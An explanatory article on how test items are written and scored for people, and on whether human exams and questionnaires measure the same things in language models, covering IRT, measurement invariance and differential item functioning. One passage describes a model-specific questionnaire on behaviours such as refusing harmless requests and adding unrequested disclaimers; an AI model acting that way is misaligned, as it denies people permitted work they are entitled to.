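# Writing Test Items for People and for Language Models, and Scoring Open-Ended Model Answers

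## How test items for people are written and scored

A test item is one question or task on a test, together with the rule for scoring it. Schools, licensing boards and employers use tests to judge abilities that nobody can observe directly. Psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational measurement, supplies the methods for building the tests and interpreting the scores. AI developers now give similar items, and sometimes the same exams, to large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The meaning of a model's score on these exams depends partly on how their writers designed them for people.

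### The parts of an item

Here is a question from an imaginary test of everyday arithmetic:

> A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20%. A week later it raises the reduced price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original price?
>
> A. It is the same.
>
> B. It is 4% lower.
>
> C. It is 4% higher.
>
> D. It is 20% lower.

The stem is everything before the options. The key is the answer that the test's writers count as correct, which here is B. A coat that cost 100 drops to 80, then rises by a fifth of 80, which is 16, so it ends at 96. The wrong options are called distractors, and a good writer chooses them with particular mistakes in mind. A attracts people who think the two changes cancel out, C attracts people who find the size of the gap but get its direction wrong, and D attracts people who stop after the first step.

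### What the score stands for

The construct is the ability or trait that a test aims to measure, in this case something like reasoning with percentages. The test records only which letters people marked, so inferring their ability from those answers requires an argument, which may be wrong.

A test goes wrong when scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, which psychometricians call construct-irrelevant variance. A pupil who reads English slowly may miss the coat question despite understanding percentages. Another may know nothing about percentages and pick B because 4% looks too odd to be there by accident. *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* (Fauss, 2025) gives the example of an algebra problem with a tennis setting, where knowing the rules of tennis should be neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the problem. A test can also measure too little of the construct.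 If every item is about shop prices, a high score is weak evidence that someone can handle interest rates or probabilities.

Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if the measurement were repeated. Classical test theory, the older of the two main statistical approaches, treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If scores on a 20-item test have a variance of 16, and 4 of that is error, reliability is 12/16, or 0.75, and a person's score would typically vary by about two points from one sitting to the next. A single item is much less reliable, because anyone can guess the answer to a four-option question with one chance in four. The effect of lucky guesses tends to even out over many items.

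A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. If the pupils barely read English, their scores on the percentages test may stay consistent from week to week but mostly reflect how well they read.

That is a failure of validity, which is how far evidence supports the meaning given to a score. The main reference on validity is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association. It sets out what test makers and test users should be able to show before they rely on a score. It isn't law, but American courts give it weight. The *Standards* treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, not of the test itself. A mathematics test might be used to place a student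 in a course, help them earn a diploma or support a college application, and evidence for the first use doesn't automatically support the other two.

Evidence can come from experts who compare the items with the subject matter, or from researchers who check whether scores predict something that matters later, as SAT scores do for academic success. Researchers can also look at how test takers arrive at their answers. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, researchers have to find out whether people reason through the problems or use a memorized procedure that happens to fit them. The difference doesn't matter when the person using the scores only cares whether the problems got solved.

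The 2014 edition is still current, but a revision is under way. NCME's *President's Message* of June 2026 described the revision as on track for public comment in early fall. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that the topics NCME members requested for the new edition included AI and automation.

### Writing the items

Professional test makers start with a specification, or blueprint, which lists the content to cover, the weight of each part and the item formats. Writers then draft items, usually more than the test needs, and experts review them for errors and ambiguity. A pilot group drawn from the intended population answers the items that pass review. The team analyzes the results and revises or removes the items that performed badly, and the remaining items become the test. In practice, teams often return to earlier stages.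 The flowchart in *The Test Development Process*, a university course outline, has an arrow from item review back to the specification.

Item writers have lists of rules for drafting. The psychometricians Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing published the best-known list in 1989, and the Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules* reprints it. Its rules include focusing each item on a single problem, keeping reading time short and avoiding trick questions. The revised version, by Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, has 31 guidelines. The online notes *Haladyna (2002)* reproduce some of them, including the advice to build distractors from students' typical errors and to avoid giveaways such as "always" and "never", or an option that repeats words from the stem. Most of these rules are meant to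 stop people from gaining or losing points for reasons other than the construct.

Haladyna and colleagues based their item-writing rules on the agreement among 27 textbooks and on 27 research studies and reviews, and intended them mainly for classroom tests. Agreement among textbooks is modest evidence because textbook authors read one another. Researchers have also tested few of the rules in experiments. *Advances in Item Design*, an article on a site devoted to Rasch measurement (a branch of test statistics), complains that the field puts more effort into analyzing answers than into working out how to ask the questions. The lists are best treated as craft knowledge about human test takers, with the pilot as the main check on whether the items work.

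### Difficulty and discrimination

Test developers judge an item mainly by two numbers from the pilot. The first is difficulty, which in classical test theory is the proportion of test takers who answer the item correctly. The name is confusing because a higher number means an easier item. If 120 of 200 people choose B on the coat question, its difficulty is 0.60.

Discrimination is how well an item separates stronger from weaker test takers. The usual measure is the correlation between getting the item right and the score on the rest of the test. Analysts leave the item itself out of that score, because otherwise it would correlate partly with itself. For an item scored right or wrong the calculation is short:

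discrimination = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average score on the other items among people who got this one right, M₀ is the same average among people who got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of those scores in the whole group, and p is the item's difficulty. If the 120 people who chose B average 14 on the other 19 items, the remaining 80 average 11, and the standard deviation is 4, then discrimination is 0.75 × 0.49, or about 0.37, which most test makers would be happy with. A value near zero means the item barely measures the ability that the rest of the test measures. A negative value means stronger test takers do worse on the item, often because the key is wrong.

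The two numbers are linked, because an item that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong can't separate test takers from one another.

### One item in four versions

In *Assessing student learning in quantum computing*, Meyer, Pollock and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed Item 15 of a 20-item survey for introductory quantum computing courses. They polled 68 instructors, kept only the topics that at least 80% of them assess, and wrote 21 objectives for the survey to cover. Item 15 covers four of these. It shows a circuit that can entangle two quantum bits, which leaves neither with a separate state, and asks about the state of one of them. The team wanted the item to have a difficulty between 0.3 and 0.9 and a discrimination of at least 0.2, preferably 0.3.

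The first pilot, in fall 2023, had 271 students. Some took a multiple-choice version and others took an open version designed to collect wrong answers that could become distractors. Interviews with six students and six instructors revealed problems the team had missed. For instance, students didn't know whether "can" in one option meant that something happened for every input or only for some.

The team rewrote the item and gave it to 621 students. The difficulty was fine, but discrimination was only 0.14. Among the bottom two-thirds of students, ranked by their score on the rest of the survey, the share choosing the key stayed flat or fell as scores rose. The weakest students often guessed right, while middling students chose a distractor that matched a real misconception. In thirty more interviews, the team found that students could also reach the key without working out one of the states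 the item was meant to test.

So the third version had two parts, which cut the chance of guessing both correctly to 4%. Of 346 students, 3% got it right. The correct answer to the first part was "none of these", and students who had correctly rejected every other option doubted themselves instead of choosing it. For the fourth version, the team added an option that stated the answer explicitly, that the single bit's state can't be written on its own in the usual notation. Of 777 students, 23% answered correctly, with a discrimination of about 0.3.

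Different students took each version, so the rise from 3% to 23% doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. But the interviews also suggest that the wording was the cause, and differences between the students alone are unlikely to explain such a large change. At 23%, the item was still harder than the team's preferred range. Meyer and colleagues had considered dropping it but kept it, partly because the topic is so important in the field. Dropping every awkward item improves a test's statistics but can leave gaps in what it covers.

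### Item response theory

The proportion correct depends on who happened to take the pilot. The coat question might have a difficulty of 0.60 among adults and 0.30 among twelve-year-olds without a word of it changing. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that deals with this by estimating the ability of test takers and the properties of items together, on one scale. The two-parameter version gives the chance of a correct answer as

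P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability. Analysts usually set the scale so that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some reference group. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which someone has an even chance of answering correctly, so in IRT a higher number does mean a harder item. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around b.

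If the coat question has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a person with θ = 1.5 is one unit above the item's difficulty, and their chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. The chance is 50% at θ = 0.5 and about 18% at θ = −0.5. If a is 0.5 instead, with b unchanged, the chance falls to 62% at θ = 1.5 and rises to 38% at θ = −0.5, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of which of these two people gave it.

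Software searches for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. A person's score can then be the estimated θ instead of a count of correct answers. Analysts can compare people who took different sets of items, provided that the sets share some items or the item parameters are already known. The Rasch model is the simpler case in which every item has the same a.

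This approach assumes that one number is enough to describe what the test measures in a person, and that once that number is known, success on one item carries no further information about success on another. Questions that share a stem tend to break the second assumption, so Meyer and colleagues scored such questions together as one item. The two-parameter formula also lets the chance of success approach zero for very weak test takers, although a person guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing.

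### Choosing an answer, writing an answer

The coat question is a selected-response item, meaning the test taker picks from options the test supplies. Without the options, it becomes a constructed-response item, which the test taker answers in their own words or numbers. The answer "4% lower" is still easy to score against a reference answer. But if the question asks why the two changes don't cancel, someone has to judge the explanation, normally with a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria. That judgment is then part of the measurement, and a scorer who gives marks for neat handwriting adds construct-irrelevant variance, just as a badly worded stem does.

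Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, writes that selected-response items are popular because they cover the content well, give reliable scores and take little time to give and mark. The quantum computing team chose machine-gradable items in the hope that more instructors would use the survey.

A language model can answer either kind of item. The tester puts the instructions, the stem and any options into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce B on one run and A on the next. Many current models write out their reasoning at length before the answer, and some testers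 also let them search the web or run code.

For a selected-response item, a short program usually then scores the model's text by finding the chosen letter and comparing it with the key. It can mark a right answer wrong if the model puts the letter somewhere unexpected. Longer answers are scored by a person or by a model grader, a second language model that judges the answer against the reference answer or the rubric. The tester's choices of prompt, sampling, tools and scorer can each change the result. Fauss, who works at the testing organization ETS, concludes that a result depends on both the model and how the tester used it.

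## Does a score on a human test mean the same thing for a model?

Suppose a pupil and a language model both get 16 of 20 items right on a percentages test. The narrowest reading of the model's score is that it shows how well the model did on these items under these conditions. The score could also be taken to mean that the model has the same ability as the pupil, to about the same degree, or to predict that the model will do about as well as the pupil on real prices and discounts. Teachers move between these readings with pupils, and this usually doesn't mislead them because so much is already known about pupils, but each reading of a model's score needs its own evidence.

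### The argument from calibration

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that scores on human tests are poor evidence of human-like traits in models. They reason that the statistics from a test's pilot, such as how strongly each item reflects the trait, hold for the population the pilot group came from, and that language models don't belong to that population. They also argue that researchers can compare scores across two populations only if the items work the same way in both, a property called measurement invariance. They add that researchers who give human tests to models rarely check for invariance, and that the checks made so far did not support it.

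Sühr and colleagues also worry that a trait such as anxiety may have no counterpart in a model. Psychologists built the theory behind personality tests from the behavior of people, who have bodies and social lives. Item statistics can't settle whether a model has the trait, because even an item with good statistics wouldn't measure a trait the model lacks.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third is close to a definition. The empirical premise is the weakest, because the checks that Sühr and colleagues cite mostly concern personality and attitude questionnaires, not exams.

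### Measurement invariance

The definition comes from the psychometrician William Meredith, who published it in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the response to the items, ξ (xi) is the test taker's level of the construct, g is the group they belong to, and F is the distribution of responses. Invariance means that once you know a test taker's level of the construct, their group doesn't help predict their responses. The groups can still differ in their average level. If people with an ability of 0.5 have an even chance of correctly answering an item about the price of a coat, models with an ability of 0.5 must have the same chance, even if most models are far above 0.5.

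Researchers usually check this with a statistical model of each item. The simplest is linear:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here αᵢ is the intercept, the average response to item i from someone at ξ = 0. The loading λᵢ is how much the response changes per unit of the construct, and εᵢ is noise. The researcher estimates the intercepts and loadings in both groups and compares them. Equal loadings mean that a unit of the trait has the same effect on answers in both groups, which psychometricians call metric invariance. Comparing group averages also requires equal intercepts. If the loading is 0.5 in both groups but the intercept is 3.5 in one and 3.0 in the other, the first group will look one unit higher on the trait even if both groups have the same average trait level.

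### A personality item in people and in GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues give the example of an item from the Big Five Inventory-2, a questionnaire that measures five broad personality traits. Respondents rate how much they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item loaded 0.60 on open-mindedness and at most 0.22 on any other trait. These loadings are standardized, so squaring one gives the share of the variance in answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for open-mindedness.

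The team then gave the questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-4 a hundred times and analyzed the runs as if they came from a hundred people. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variance in answers to the item. Its loading on neuroticism was nearly the same, at 0.24. The item is therefore a very weak measure of open-mindedness in GPT-4, if the model has such a trait.

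This evidence is weaker than it looks. The team had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, and it compared the loadings by eye instead of testing the difference. A more basic problem is that a standardized loading depends on how much the test takers differ. If the item had the same slope and noise in people and in GPT-4, but the hundred runs varied in open-mindedness only about a third as much as people do, the standardized loading would still fall from 0.60 to about 0.25. Sühr and colleagues report that invariance also failed when they created more variation, for instance by telling the model to play different characters, so their conclusion doesn't rest on this item alone.

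Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoid the problem by comparing 56 models, treating each as one respondent. They used a 300-item personality questionnaire in which agreeing with some items indicates more of a trait and agreeing with others indicates less. A calm person disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool". A respondent who favors high numbers regardless of an item's content will agree with both. Across respondents, average answers to the two kinds of item should therefore correlate negatively if traits drive the answers, and positively if a habit of answering high or low does.

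For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. Under the team's statistical model, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from this response bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, that share is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, it ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

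Most of the 56 were fairly small open models. The ten proprietary ones, tested in spring 2026, were less biased, and on two of the five traits their typical bias was no larger than a typical person's. The problem may keep shrinking as models improve, but the same questionnaire clearly measured different things in people and models.

The answer format may be part of the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a method that inferred values from free text instead of ratings and largely recovered the structure that psychologists find in human values. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to invariance tests altogether, on the grounds that even human data often fail them and that they are irrelevant when the goal is to make a model imitate invented people. That seems right for imitation, which researchers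 can judge directly, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to say that a model is more agreeable than the average person.

### What the questionnaires predict

A questionnaire could fail every invariance test and still predict how a model behaves. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether questionnaire scores predicted behavior in 17 models. For instance, they compared scores on a sexism questionnaire with the gender stereotypes in reference letters the same models wrote. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, meaning that models with less prejudiced answers tended, if anything, to show more bias in the practical task.

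Sühr and colleagues would replace human tests with tests designed for AI. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried this with 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers formed five highly reliable scales, but when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. Only wordiness showed much agreement, at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded. Test makers therefore still have to check scores against behavior, even when the items are written for models.

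Stable profiles are also weak evidence that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that nine models gave such repeatable answers to seven questionnaires that the answers could identify the model. But answers can identify a model without measuring the traits the questionnaires are meant to measure.

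### One test taker or many?

Sühr and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a population, while Meyer, Garcia and Wulff treated each model as an individual. This choice affects how to interpret a score. Suppose a model picks the key on the coat question in 70 of 100 runs. If the model is one test taker, the runs are repeated measurements and it has a 70% chance of answering correctly. If it is a population, 70 members know the answer and 30 don't.

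These two pictures predict different correlations between items. In a real population, people who get the coat question right are more likely to get the next item right. But if the tester asks a model each item in a fresh conversation, two answers labeled "run 12" are connected only by the label. Across runs of the same model, the correlation between items will be zero apart from chance, so the analysis has no trait to find. Sühr and colleagues kept earlier answers in the conversation, so the answers within a run can be consistent with each other. Some of that consistency could come from the model continuing a pattern in its previous answers.

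People have also tried using models as stand-ins for human populations. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, treated a model's probability for each answer option as the share of pupils who would choose it. Larger models were far too confident. A statistical correction helped, but the match with real pupils stayed weak. Having a model play a series of characters makes its answers more varied, but not in the way that people's answers vary. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models answering surveys in character, found that the invented respondents use too little of the rating scale and answer too consistently across questions that people treat as separate.

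For exams, it usually makes sense to treat one model with its prompt, settings and tools as the test taker, because that is what somebody will use. Repeated runs then show how reliable its score is. Calibrating a test on models would take a sample of many such systems, and it isn't obvious what a representative sample would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many of them were adapted from a handful of originals, so they aren't 4,500 independent test takers.

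### The bar exam

Sühr and colleagues' argument is harder to make for exams than for personality questionnaires, because exam answers can be right or wrong and scoring them doesn't require assuming that the model has feelings. In the best-known example, OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers in many American states, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and other written tasks. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297, well above even Arizona's high passing threshold of 273.

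Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile. It fitted a chart from a February sitting of the Illinois bar exam, when most candidates are retaking the test after failing in July. Other comparison groups give quite different results:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February test takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
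| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume a normal distribution of scores, and the researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Still, every row uses the same GPT-4 answers and changes only the people they are compared with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues more generally that "human-level" means little until someone specifies which humans.

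Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score almost exactly (75.6% correct, against the original 75.7%). The written score is less secure because the graders were lawyers without training in bar exam grading, reported no formal rubric, and compared GPT-4's essays with model answers whose own scores were unknown. The multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. A bare instruction gave 70.9% and a prompt with worked examples gave 79.5%, enough to move GPT-4 from the 48th to the 82nd percentile among people who passed.

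GPT-4 did answer about three-quarters of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, and later models are far stronger, but this doesn't show that it has a lawyer's ability. Martínez notes that the exam covers general law instead of the law of any one state, that lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work, and that a closed-book exam is practically open-book for a model trained on so much text. People who pass have also had years of legal training, which gives them knowledge and skills that the exam doesn't test.

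There is hardly any evidence that a model's exam score predicts how well it would do legal work. Fauss observes that the usual evidence is missing because models that pass don't go on to represent clients. Researchers could get similar evidence by giving a range of models both the exam and a set of real legal tasks, then checking whether the models with better exam scores also did better work. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but it shows a kind of failure that the exam's designers had little reason to test for.

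### Using scores without a shared trait

The scores may be useful even if they don't measure a human trait. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studies why benchmarks, the shared test sets that developers use to compare models, have worked so well despite their flaws. In an essay of the same title, Hardt argues that benchmarks mainly provide a ranking of models. Image classifiers rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, as on the much larger ImageNet. The order held even when researchers retrained the classifiers on a deliberately messy dataset called ImageNot. Accuracies changed between datasets, but a developer choosing between two designs only needs the order.

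Sühr and colleagues accept this defense for models trained on the same data, but language models usually aren't. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and found conflicting rankings, even between benchmarks for similar skills. The rankings became much more consistent after every model got the same extra training for each benchmark. This method helps a researcher find the model with the most potential, but it doesn't show a customer how the product performs as sold. A ranking of models also doesn't show where a person would place in it. Hardt agrees with the critics that test scores are especially deceptive in comparisons between humans and machines.

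Another option is to define an ability by its tasks. On this view, anything that reliably works out percentages can do percentages, however it does so, and measurement invariance is no more a concern than it is for a pocket calculator. Sampling statistics also support this approach. If a tester draws 200 items at random from a defined pool and a model gets 160 right, its success rate on the whole pool is probably between 74% and 86%. This kind of estimate works for any test taker and needs no theory of traits.

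Human exams rarely work this way, though. Their writers choose items on which people differ and drop those everybody gets right, so the exams don't test the abilities people share. Davis warned about this in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, when GPT-3 was the leading language model. A model then might correctly explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but fail to say whether you can fold a watermelon. Newer models have much more common sense, but human exams are still a poor way to find out what they lack. The task-based defense works best for tests that sample the intended work directly.

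Neither defense puts models and people on one scale. Nguyen, Fang and Oberski (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, try to do that with a calibrated human test. They gave GPT-4 with Vision and Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision 88 mathematics items from TIMSS 2011, an international study that tested about 4,000 eighth-grade pupils in each of 56 countries and regions. TIMSS had already published the items' difficulty and discrimination, estimated with item response theory. The researchers held those values fixed and estimated each model's ability on the pupils' scale. GPT-4's estimated ability was above every country's average, although its margin of error overlapped with South Korea's.

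This is a big improvement on comparing a model with a few students or crowd workers. But it assumes invariance, because the item parameters were estimated from pupils' answers. Suppose two items both have a discrimination of 1.5, but one is easy (difficulty −1) and the other hard (difficulty 2). A test taker who gets only the easy item right receives an estimated ability of 0.5, and so does one who gets only the hard item right. At that ability, the first pattern has a probability of about 82% and the second less than 1%. A model that often produces the second kind of pattern still gets a respectable place on the scale, but one that means little. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of human tests for models is debatable, but argue that they are still better than benchmarks nobody has validated.

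*Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025), a paper in the journal *Intelligence*, instead used results from 591 models to cut three large benchmarks to about 60 questions each. The short versions had reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99 and correlated at about 0.90 with the full ones. Part of that reliability may come from how widely the models vary in ability. The 20-item test with a reliability of 0.75 would reach 0.96 if the variance of its true scores were eight times as large and its errors stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues also doubt that invariance holds between models. MMLU, a popular benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law raises a model's average much more than extra training in chemistry does, and it would be odd to call the resulting difference in scores a difference in general intelligence.

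The paper suggests that short tests would make it practical to compare models directly with people. Short tests would make recruiting people cheaper, but the comparison would still depend on whether each question is about equally hard for people and models of the same overall ability. Researchers can only find that out by giving both groups the same questions.

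## Where people and models of equal score answer differently

People and models with similar average scores can differ widely on individual items. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, collected answers to a 22-item high-school chemistry test from 931 students and six chatbots. The students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%. On item 16, which follows a solution through several changes of volume and concentration, 92% of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 43% of the students'. On item 15, about the volumes of reacting gases, the chatbots got 37% right and the students 78%.

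### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. DIF is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the idea to American disputes in the 1960s and 1970s over whether tests discriminated against Black students. Scheuneman published a very similar definition in 1979.

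If 80% of models and 60% of pupils answer the coat question correctly, the gap isn't necessarily DIF, because the models may simply be better at percentages. To look for DIF, an analyst compares models and pupils who have the same score on the other 19 items. Suppose that among those who got 15 of the 19 right, 75% of pupils but only 50% of models answer the coat question correctly. The item then works against models, even though they do better on it overall.

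Differential item functioning (DIF) is relative because the comparison usually relies on the rest of the same test. An item can show DIF against chatbots even if they mostly get it right, as long as they do even better on the other items. An advantage that is equally large on every item, such as from memorizing the whole answer key, won't show up as DIF.

### The regression test

Zeinfeld and colleagues tested each item with a logistic regression:

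ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

P is the chance of a correct answer. The left side is its log-odds, which is 0 when P is 50% and rises as P rises. R is the number of other items the test taker got right, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. For people, β₀ sets how easy the item is, and β₁ is how much each extra point on the rest of the test raises the log-odds. For chatbots, β₂ shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every score, and β₃ lets the shift change with the score.

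If β₀ = −3, β₁ = 0.25, β₂ = −1 and β₃ = 0, a person with 12 other items right has a 50% chance of getting this one right, and a chatbot with the same score has a 27% chance. At 16 right, the chances are 73% and 50%. The chatbot's chance is lower at every score, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. If β₂ is instead −3 and β₃ is 0.25, the two have equal chances at 12, but the person's chance is higher at 8 (27% to 12%) and the chatbot's is higher at 16 (88% to 73%). This is non-uniform DIF, and a single average gap would hide it.

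The researchers fitted the equation with ability alone, then added β₂, then β₃. They flagged an item if either addition improved the fit more than chance would explain (p < 0.05) and the two together raised McFadden's R² by at least 0.035. They included the second condition because even trivial differences are statistically significant in big samples. McFadden's R² is 1 − ℓ/ℓ₀, where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted equation gives to the observed answers, and ℓ₀ is the same quantity for an equation with β₀ only.

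### Six chatbots on two tests

The second test was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with answers from over 4,800 people. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three developers: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model received each test as a PDF 20 times and returned a list of answers each time, for a total of 120 answer sheets per test.

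The regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items, of which four favored the chatbots and six favored the students. On the entrance exam, it flagged 10 of 40 items, of which six favored the chatbots and four favored people.

To check for false positives, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with a random sample of people and reran the method 50 times for each test. It never flagged an item on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it flagged three items in 8 to 11 of the 50 runs each. All three had very low discrimination, with item-total correlations of 0.11 or less. Matching test takers on the rest of the test is of little use for such items, so they recommend the method only for items with a correlation of at least 0.20. One of the three, item 5, was also among the ten flagged in the comparison with chatbots.

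The team also ran the older Mantel–Haenszel test, which sorts test takers into bands by score, compares the two groups' odds of success within each band and combines the results into one ratio. Rogers and Swaminathan (1993), in *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures for detecting differential item functioning*, note that it isn't designed to find gaps that vary with ability. A bigger problem here is that the published directions look reversed. For all 20 items the regression flagged, the Mantel–Haenszel table gives the advantage to the other group. In chemistry, the eight items it lists as favoring chatbots are exactly the eight that chatbots got right less often than students. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the disagreement as a reason to distrust the noisier method, but noise wouldn't reverse every item. A swapped label is a likelier cause, and until someone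 checks the code, the regression results are the ones to use.

### What the flagged items have in common

DIF statistics show where the groups differ but not why. Explaining the difference is a separate stage, according to the online chapter *Differential Item Functioning*, and normally requires experts to read the items. Two chemistry experts did this for the flagged chemistry items and judged that the four that favored chatbots reward consistent use of a rule. Students miss one of these if they think that table salt consists of atoms instead of ions, and another if they consider only the mass of the original piece of metal and forget the rest of the reacting system. The chatbots mostly avoided both mistakes.

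Students did better than the chatbots on two items with diagrams, one of which shows the particles in a solution but leaves out the solvent. They also did better where the wording implied something it didn't spell out. In item 15, the statement that the volumes were measured under the same conditions implies that the volumes of the gases are proportional to their amounts. Item 14 gives the volume of one mole of gas, and test takers have to realize that it doesn't apply to the liquid in the same equation. They then need several steps to get from a volume to a mass, and the experts thought such long calculations also held the chatbots back.

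These explanations are plausible but easy to think of once the results are known. The experts knew whether each item favored the students or the chatbots, and they didn't compare the flagged items with the unflagged ones. The explanation about long calculations is the weakest, because item 16 also takes several steps and the chatbots did far better on it than the students.

### Twenty runs are not twenty people

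The regression treats the 120 chatbot answer sheets as 120 independent test takers, but they come from six chatbots. Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of clustering:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answer sheets, m is the number from each chatbot, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same chatbot on an item. If ρ is 0.9, the 120 sheets give about as much information as seven independent ones.

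Repeated runs of one model can produce very similar answers. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), Zhou, Liu and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 536 times to answer 15 fraction problems as a typical student would. The model produced five patterns of right and wrong answers, and 64% of the runs got every problem right. The 536 students in the comparison group produced 267 patterns.

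The false-alarm check doesn't detect this problem, because the people who stood in for the chatbots were independent of one another. A fairer check would copy the answers of six students 20 times each, with small changes, and would probably produce many more false alarms. Gaps as wide as those on items 15 and 16 are hard to dismiss for these six chatbots, but six are too few to say much about other chatbots.

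Pooling the six chatbots' results also hides differences between them. The chatbots got item 14 right 46% of the time, which could mean that each fails about half the time or that three nearly always fail. Their total scores formed two clusters, with the older models well below the newer ones, so some of the weaknesses may occur mainly in models from 2024.

### Weaknesses that newer models have lost

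Better evidence on diagrams comes from a 21-item physics test about how motion looks from moving viewpoints. The test was not public when the models took it. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models each item 30 times and compared the results with those of 267 first-year physics students. The students averaged 62%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash 97%. GPT-5.2 scored 73% with reasoning off and about 85% with it on. The models had to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose an answer, so the researchers could see where each answer went wrong.

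Reasoning mode mostly corrected errors in physics, but not misread pictures. On an item about a pendulum in free fall, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 60% to 100%. Another item shows a drone flying at right angles to a boat's path and asks for the drone's speed as seen from the boat. 84% of students answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 was wrong in all 30 runs because it read the drone's path as running partly along the boat's. Its score stayed near zero with reasoning on. Gemini 3 Flash got the same item right in 93% of runs. Its lowest score was 57%, on an item about the angle of the water surface in a container sliding down a rough slope.

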